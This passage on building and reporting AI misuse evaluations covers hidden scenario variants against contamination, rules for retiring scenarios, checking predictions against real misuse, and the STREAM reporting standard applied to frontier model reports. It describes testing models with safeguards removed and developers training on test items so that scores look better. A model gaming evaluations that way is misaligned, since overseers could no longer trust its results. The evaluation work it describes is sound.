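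Testers may not see a model's full ability even after removing its safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them. The training that stops a model from refusing may also make it less capable. Testers can check for this by giving both versions harmless tasks about as hard as the dangerous ones. If the version without safeguards does worse, its scores on the dangerous tasks are probably too low as well.

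### Updating and retiring scenarios

A scenario can become outdated within months because developers fix the failures it revealed, offenders change their tools, or the prompts end up in training data. Testers can prepare for this by writing several variants from the same specification and keeping some hidden. In a fraud scenario, the variants would keep the fraudster's goal, budget and bottleneck but change the names, cover story and order of requests.

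Suppose a new model fails 2% of conversations based on old variants and 9% of those based on hidden ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the developer has probably trained the model on the old variants or adjusted its filters to match them. Testers can check the difficulty by running both sets on a model released before any of the variants existed.

Replacing all the variants at once would make results impossible to compare over time. It is better to keep some hidden variants for several rounds and, whenever the others change, run the old and new sets on the same model. If that model fails 4% of the old set and 6% of the new one, a 6% failure rate for the next model on the new set doesn't mean safety has got worse.

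New incidents should lead to new scenarios. The developer will probably have blocked the offenders' exact prompts, so testers should change one field, such as the language or tool access, and see whether the fix still works.

Rules for retiring a scenario should exist before anyone knows the results, or a developer could drop a test because its model did badly. Good reasons include leaked prompts, a grader that experts no longer trust, and evidence that offenders no longer need the kind of help being tested. Testers might also stop using a scenario to compare models once all the leading models have passed its hidden variants two rounds in a row. They can still run a small sample after each update, as with refusal tests. Publishing the reason for each retirement would prevent the kind of confusion that arose when Anthropic stopped mentioning its earlier doubts about LAB-Bench.

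The hardest thing to check is whether test scores predict later misuse. Before release, a developer could record the failure rate it expects for each scenario, and six months later have experts grade real conversations in which its investigators found the same kind of misuse. If the test predicted that fraudsters would get usable help 3% of the time and the real figure was 30%, the scenario or the simulated user would need revising.

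Even this comparison would be imperfect. Investigators may be more likely to notice conversations where the model helped, which would make the test look too optimistic. They may also miss the most careful offenders. And a developer that fixes a weakness after a bad test result will see less of that misuse, so the prediction will look wrong even though the test was useful. Outsiders would need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer has the conversations.

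### Trade-offs in the design

A test can't be as specific, open and realistic as possible while also covering every threat, resisting contamination and posing no danger to outsiders.

| Choice | Advantage | Cost | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific scenarios over broad coverage | Failures relate to a known actor, task and harm | Other threats go untested | Broad, cheap tests for every release and detailed scenarios for the worst threats |
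| Secret items over reproducible tests | Developers can't train on the items, and offenders can't copy them | Outsiders can't repeat the test or find its faults | Public code and a few redacted examples, with the full set available to an independent tester |
| Realism over safety | Results apply better to real attacks | The test may harm outsiders or teach a dangerous skill | Realistic simulations with strict limits on access |

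Anthropic recommends releasing enough code and data for others to reproduce a wellbeing test. Misuse tests have a stronger case for secrecy because their items may help an offender. But a developer that keeps its own test secret asks the public to trust both the questions and the grading, so an independent tester should have access to both.

### What a report should disclose

STREAM is a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and interpretation of the results. Reviewers give a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

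Under STREAM, developers can leave sensitive details out of a report if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift studies. It also assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could comply fully by clearly describing a bad test.

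Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, full details of the elicitation, or a specific result that would have changed the conclusion. For individual tests, OpenAI's best reporting at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

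All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and some of its criteria require judgement. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. The reports also predate STREAM, so the comparison shows what they left out, not whether companies have followed the standard since.

Most of the criteria also suit a scenario test. The Canadian government guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, likewise recommends stating a test's purpose and the situations it is meant to inform. A report on the romance-fraud scenario might include the following (details invented for illustration):

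| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Three experienced fraudsters with weak English and $2,000 a month, who would otherwise use templates and translation software |
| Model version | The version released to the public, with its date |
| Safeguards | Usual refusal training and filters, but no account bans |
| Tools | Web search and file uploads, but no ability to send messages |
| Attempts | 400 scenarios, 5 runs each, up to 30 turns per conversation |
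| Elicitation | Two weeks of work on the simulated user's instructions |
| Grading | LLM judge, with experts checking every flagged conversation and 300 others |
| Excluded runs | 12 software errors, with results both with and without them |
| Result that would have changed the decision | Delay release if the true failure rate could plausibly be above 5% |

The last row covers one of the items missing from all three reports. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example for a biology test on which novices score 60%. A model score below that would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill and would lead to more testing. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 did give thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted the report to explain what combination of results would change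 the overall judgement. They don't think this rule must be binding, since new evidence may give a developer good reason to revise it.

A rule based on the highest plausible failure rate also gives developers a reason to run large enough tests. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below 5%, a model tested on 100 independent scenarios can pass only with no failures, but one tested on 1,000 could pass with about 35.
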